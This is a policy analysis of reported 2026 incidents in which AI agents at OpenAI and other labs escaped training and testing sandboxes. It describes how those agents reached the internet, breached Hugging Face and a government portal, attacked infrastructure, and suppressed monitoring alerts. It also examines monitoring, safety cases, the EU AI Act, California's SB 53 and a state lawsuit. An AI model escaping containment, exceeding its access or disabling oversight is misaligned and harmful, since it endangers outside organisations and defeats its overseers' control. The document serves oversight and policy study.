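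OpenAI's safety case for this run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. The second held for this incident but not for others. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that a later review found more agents that had reached outside services in a similar way, and that the monitoring had not rated all of those cases as seriously as OpenAI expected. When an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, this was sometimes taken as a sign that it hadn't reached an outside service.

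OpenAI says the training already penalised this behaviour correctly. In reinforcement learning, a model has to attempt something before the grader can penalise it, so some bad attempts are a normal part of training, and the sandbox has to contain them even when the scoring is right. A test of the finished model might have shown that it had learned not to do this, but the model would already have sent the requests to the chatbot during training.

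OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. The company added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the access, and decided not to continue training that model.

No capability threshold required the pause. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework would have allowed OpenAI to fix the filter and continue, provided it already had the safeguards a model of that capability needed. The safety case gave OpenAI a clear reason to stop, because it stated an assumption that turned out to be false. This is decent evidence for writing safety cases before a run.

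### What a capability trigger could have caught

Sorted by stage, the cases look like this:

| Stage | Case | Who noticed | Would a capability trigger have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Agents' messages and internet access, May 2026 | An OpenAI team, within three weeks | Probably not: alignment and containment failed, and the warning did not reach the right people |
| Training | Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI's evaluators, within days | Yes |
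| Training | Internet access, 20 September 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring, within 15 minutes | No: containment failed, and people were slow to stop the run |
| Testing | Claude Opus 4 checkpoint, 2025 | Apollo Research | No: the problem was alignment |
| Testing | Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Hugging Face, within five days of the break-in | In part: a better estimate of the model's ability might have led to monitoring |
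| Testing | Breaches by Anthropic's and Meta's models, 2026 | The companies disclosed them in July and August | No: containment failed |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | OpenAI, during monitored use | No: tests before deployment missed the behaviour |

Capability still mattered in all of these incidents. Earlier OpenAI models gave up when they met a barrier, and a model has to be able to find software flaws to escape through one. But the ability that caused the trouble was often some distance below the level a framework treats as most dangerous. Sol was rated High, not Critical, and Internal Model 1 was similar in scale.

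A trigger based on behaviour would have worked better. After July, OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of the simulated tests. A result like that in June would have been a strong reason to watch every agent in the real evaluation. But OpenAI designed the test with hindsight, and a model could score low because it recognised the test.

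The cases also complicate the argument for testing earlier. Two of the most serious groups of incidents happened during tests of dangerous capabilities, in which companies remove safeguards, give a model tools and ask it to attack something. If a framework required these tests every few checkpoints, the company would run more of them, on models with less safety training. This doesn't justify delaying tests until release, because the same model would be no less dangerous then. But a framework that requires tests during training also needs to require safeguards for the tests themselves, and the frameworks mostly require safeguards only in response to test results.

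### The replay of the July records

Business Today reports that in October OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from the July incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to stop the agents before they reached outside services.

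If so, the improvement is very large, since the real alert came eight days after the break-in began. But the company was testing its own system, so the result should probably get less weight than the figures alone would justify.

During its August investigation, OpenAI had adjusted its monitors specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour in the incident. The replay therefore shows that the system can catch a known attack, but not how well it would detect an unfamiliar one or how many false alarms it would raise in an ordinary week.

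The timing also suggests that the replay began with the escape in July. Agents had first reached the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach. An alert within half an hour of that first access would have been far more useful, because OpenAI could have corrected the training before the behaviour became established.

An alert also does not stop anything by itself. The tests continued after the company received a report from its own team in May and an alert in June. The September incident is a better guide to how the new system performs, because nobody knew the answer in advance. The software did well then, and most of the delay came afterwards, while people decided whether to stop the run.

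*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique of the August report on the forum LessWrong, agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the July incident. But it objects that OpenAI describes such measures as reducing misalignment when they only treat its symptoms. The objection seems right. Monitoring makes a model with a strong tendency to break out safer, but the model still has the tendency, and a more capable successor might learn to hide it.

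### How much the cases can support

Outsiders have checked only small parts of this record. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the July breach, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page report is the most detailed outside study of how an internal-only model behaved. It covers the attack on Hugging Face well, but leaves out the training in May and June, when the behaviour formed, and most of the week in which the agents attacked OpenAI's own network. METR's current work on OpenAI's largest RL run may fill some of that gap for a later model. METR's investigation at Anthropic instead examined how AI affected the company's research.

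The remaining information comes mainly from the companies, which decide what to investigate and how to classify each event. That classification can affect whether they disclose it. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it within a day of making the connection. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes a separate episode, which OpenAI treated as an example of misalignment. OpenAI says the industry has no clear standard for reporting such examples, and accepts that it needs to expand its own disclosure practices.

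Some cases take weeks to find. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal and opened both public and private files. The Australian authorities said that it had not accessed anyone's personal data. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the government after another 30 days. The company has since notified dozens of organisations about agents that got past security controls or affected their systems in other unwanted ways. It expects its review to last several months, and more cases will probably emerge.

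Most of the incidents here involve OpenAI, but that doesn't show that its models are the most dangerous. OpenAI has published timelines, extracts from its models' reasoning and its own mistakes in unusual detail, and a company that looked less carefully or published less would appear safer. OpenAI's models may still be the most dangerous, but the public record isn't enough to tell.

No company appears to have published how often its internal models work without incident. If agents carried out ten million tasks inside OpenAI in the first half of 2026, a few dozen serious escapes would be a far lower rate than if they had carried out ten thousand. The cases show that an unreleased model can harm people outside the company that built it, but they don't provide the rate of incidents, which a company would need to judge how much monitoring is worth its cost.

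## What the law requires before release

Most of what outsiders know about the incidents of 2025 and 2026 comes from companies that chose to publish it, but a law can make disclosure mandatory. The European Union and California impose some duties on companies before they release a model, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. In some respects these laws cover more than the companies' own triggers do. The EU treats a model's life as starting on the first day of pretraining, and California requires companies to report on the risks of models that only their staff use. But none of these laws sets a deadline for testing a model that a company never plans to release.

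### Training under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that today's frontier models almost certainly exceed. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, including those that come from developing it, report serious incidents, and protect the model from attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act allowed the European Commission to start enforcing them in August 2026.

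A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can fall due in the middle of a training run. Companies plan their computation well in advance, so one that budgets 10²⁶ operations for a run knows long before the run ends that the model will qualify. The three companies' frameworks do not require them to tell a government about a run merely because of its size.

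In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the view that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pretraining run and includes everything the company does to the model afterwards, before or after release. The company therefore can't treat a checkpoint from the middle of an RL run as a separate model with no duties attached yet.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter deals with severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign any of the code.

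Signatories promise to run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's lifecycle, at trigger points that they define and justify in their own frameworks. They can base these on time, training computation, stage of development or who has access to the model, among other things. This requirement brings back a practice similar to the testing intervals that the three companies adopted in 2023 and 2024 and later dropped.

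The requirement's effect depends on the trigger points each company picks. Suppose a company promises a short evaluation after every RL stage and another before staff get access. An RL stage that uses only 5% more computation but makes the model a much better hacker would then trigger a test. If the company had instead promised to test after each fourfold increase in computation, the same stage would not trigger one. To change that, the Commission would have to object to the company's reasons for choosing that measure.

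The chapter requires the company to do a full assessment, with more thorough evaluations, at least once before placing the model on the market. By then the company must also send the Commission a report on the model, which should describe how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Commission can therefore learn about internal use, though probably after it has happened.

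Signatories also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves. As written, this requires them to decide during training. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's own frameworks contain no requirement this general.

### A model that never reaches the market

Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether any of this applies to a model that the company never sells or releases. The argument that it doesn't apply rests mostly on the Act's articles. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act also defines a provider of a general-purpose model partly by whether it places the model on the market, so a company that never does so may not be a provider.

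Most of the case for coverage comes from recital 97, a passage in the preamble to the EU AI Act. It exempts a company's own model used for "purely internal processes", but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that writes much of the code for a product sold in Europe might fail the first condition. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, which suggests the exemption may not apply to frontier models at all.

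A model can also come within the Act through internal use. The Act counts supplying an AI system for a company's own use in the Union as putting it into service, and the recital treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. A Californian company that let engineers in its Dublin office use an unreleased coding agent might therefore bring the model within the Act, even if the agent had no customers.

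Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the case for coverage is weakest when a company only trains and tests a model. OpenAI's Internal Model 1, which took part in the Hugging Face breach, was probably outside the Act for that reason. Anthropic's Model 2 is more likely to be covered because staff used it heavily for coding, but Anthropic could argue that the model's work was not essential because its engineers would have built the same products without it. No court appears to have settled the question.

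Timing is also a problem, because a company may not know during a training run whether it will release the model. If it releases the model, the Commission can ask afterwards whether it carried out the evaluations it had promised to do during training. If it abandons the model, as OpenAI did after the incident of 20 September, the duties may never have clearly applied.

### California's SB 53 and internal use

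California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under its definition, a company "deploys" a frontier model when it lets someone outside the company use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Use by a company's own staff does not count as deployment. Giving the model to an outsider mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count either, so a company can send an unreleased model to Apollo Research or METR for evaluation without deploying it.

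If SB 53 tied all its duties to deployment, it would miss internal models entirely. But the law separately requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company:

- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight
- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
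- protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is similar in scope to the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* observes that including internal use expands what companies must do to comply.

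The law does not define "extensively", a weakness it shares with OpenAI's undefined "large-scale" deployments. SB 53 also mostly requires companies to describe their approach, so a company with a modest approach can comply by describing it accurately.

SB 53 addresses training less than internal use. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run intended to use more than 10²⁶ operations, but a model becomes a "frontier model" only once its training, including fine-tuning and RL, has exceeded that amount. In a run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations, checkpoints from the first quarter therefore don't qualify. Later ones presumably do, but SB 53 doesn't require the company to evaluate them during the run.

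Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and reports to the office. The company must publish a transparency report, with summaries of the risk assessments and their results, only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

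Suppose a company finishes a model in February 2027, assesses the risk of letting its staff use it, and reports to the state at the end of each quarter:

| Event | Summary to the state | Public transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March: staff start using the model | Due by 31 March | None |
| 1 May: an outside organisation begins to test it | No additional summary | None, because evaluation is not deployment |
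| 1 July: a new assessment covers agents that help to train the next model | Due by 30 September | None |
| 1 November: the first customer gets access | Summaries continue if staff keep using the model | Due by 1 November |

If the company had no customer for the model, SB 53 would let it use the model for years without publishing a report on it, as long as it sent the state a summary every quarter. Anthropic's 30-day clause might require a public analysis of the same model, but only if the company judged it significantly riskier than earlier ones. SB 53 has no such condition, so it covers more models than Anthropic's clause but requires less public disclosure. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind promises in its safety framework to publish anything about such a model.

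The word "any" may mean that a company must summarize only the assessments it has carried out. The company has to describe in its framework how it assesses internal use, so it can't ignore internal use altogether, but it could write a framework that leads to few assessments.

### When a promise becomes a legal duty

SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes, so violating that framework can now break the law. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The requirement applies to the framework a company publishes under the law, which may not be the document people usually read. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. A court enforcing either document would still have to interpret any vague clauses in it.

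Promises a company makes outside its framework can still have legal consequences. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI can change the stage reviews and monitoring rules described in its blog posts, but it risks violating the law if it claims to follow them when it doesn't.

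The public may learn little about how SB 53 is enforced. In an early complaint in February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

SB 53 also requires companies to report any "critical safety incident". They have 15 days to do so, but only 24 hours if the incident puts someone in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. The requirement covers internal models, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if somebody dies or is hurt. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

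The Hugging Face breach probably met none of those conditions. It might have met the remaining condition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's test measured hacking, so that exclusion wouldn't clearly apply. The state would still have to show both the deception and the increased risk. A company could plausibly have decided that it didn't have to report the breach, even though it was one of the most serious known attacks by an unreleased model.

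### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble the California law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it requires large developers' frameworks to address catastrophic risk from internal use, and developers must send the state confidential summaries of their assessments. Like SB 53, it does not require tests at particular points in training. It is stricter than SB 53 on incidents, which companies must report within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services.

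The amendments also removed the ban, in the version New York's legislature passed in June 2025, on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law mainly requires companies to describe and report risks.

Whether Illinois's SB 315 covers a model before release likewise depends on whether the law counts use by the company's own staff as deployment and whether it imposes any separate duty on internal use.

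### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over what it did before release. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code provision on public nuisance. Both are much older and more general than SB 53, on which the case doesn't directly rest.

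California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted Headwaters Wire article, reports that these policies include the continuous monitoring called for in the Preparedness Framework. If so, the state is trying to hold OpenAI to a document the company adopted voluntarily.

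The nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI having broken a promise. A public nuisance harms a community or a considerable number of people, and California argues that the potential harm from unsafe training and testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Under this theory, it doesn't matter whether OpenAI had deployed the models or whether they had crossed a capability threshold, so the claim could cover conduct that falls outside both SB 53's definition of an incident and OpenAI's framework.

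The state's objection that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes these protections while experimenting with and training its models" is one of its weaker allegations, because removing safeguards is a normal part of testing for dangerous capabilities. Running those tests without adequate isolation or monitoring is much harder to defend, and OpenAI itself has said that earlier signals could have prevented the breach.

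The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's own finding, from early October, that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

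California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. But an order on how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its agents would probably affect the company more than the penalties would.

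OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned behaviour, and would keep working with the attorney general's office. The complaint about being singled out is somewhat fair, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into other organisations' systems. It is less useful as a defence, because if every lab knew about the problem, the state can more easily argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the breach.

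A group of nonprofits has taken a broader approach under the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before the state's lawsuit, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. It seeks an injunction but not damages.

No court appears to have ruled on California's allegations. A judge could decide that the general laws don't apply, that OpenAI's statements were not misleading, or that its precautions were reasonable by the standards of the time. A ruling for California would give other companies a reason to secure their training and testing, but it would do so only after the harm was done, by showing them what a court had found inadequate.

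### The case for and against legal duties at this stage

The best argument for legal duties is that the people at risk have no dealings with the company. Customers who dislike how a company tests its products can buy from another company, but Hugging Face could not opt out of OpenAI's tests. California argues in its complaint that businesses and governments should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A company that bears little of the cost of an accident will probably spend too little on prevention, and competition makes this worse. A legal duty applies to its rivals too, at least within the same jurisdiction.

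Legislators have to act on limited evidence. A California State Assembly committee analysis quotes a warning that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. The same analysis describes SB 1047, the 2024 bill that would have required companies to have safety protocols and a way to shut a model down before they started training it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The incidents of 2026 have strengthened the case for that kind of rule, since several of them began during training or testing, but they don't show that the particular protocols in SB 1047 would have worked.

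Detailed rules can go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's changing monitoring rules show. SB 53 deals with this partly by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year from 2027. A law can also set a general duty and leave the methods to the company.

Legal liability may also make companies less open. California now quotes some of OpenAI's publications against it, and companies that see this may write less down or promise less. That is a reason to prefer duties that don't depend on what a company has chosen to say. If every developer had to report when an agent reached an outside system without permission, OpenAI would lose nothing by being candid.

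SB 53 largely addresses the companies' objections about confidentiality. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Companies can redact what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Because of this protection, the public won't know whether a company reported a serious risk or whether anyone at the office understood it. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but SB 53 doesn't require it to publish even totals from the internal-use summaries. Employees are a partial check, because they can see models that outsiders can't and SB 53 protects certain staff who report dangers.

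The state probably couldn't do much with a worrying summary. If six companies each sent four summaries a year, a small team could read all 24 but couldn't tell from them alone whether they were accurate. To check, the team would need the test results, the records of what agents did, and people able to interpret them. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that groups such as METR have told Congress that many companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A regulator would have to evaluate those monitors too.

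California's investigation shows how hard it is for outsiders to get such evidence. Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal inquiry in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. The office told the L.A. Times that the company had left detailed questions unanswered, so the state didn't know the extent of the problem (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026). OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively, and a court may have to decide what it must provide while the models keep changing.

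The EU gave its regulator stronger powers than California did. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers would work well for checking a company's claims about an unreleased model, but the Commission can use them only if the Act covers that model. California's law sets a clearer duty on internal use but gives the state less ability to check whether companies meet it. Giving the Office of Emergency Services a right to see the assessment behind a summary would probably help more than asking companies for summaries more often.
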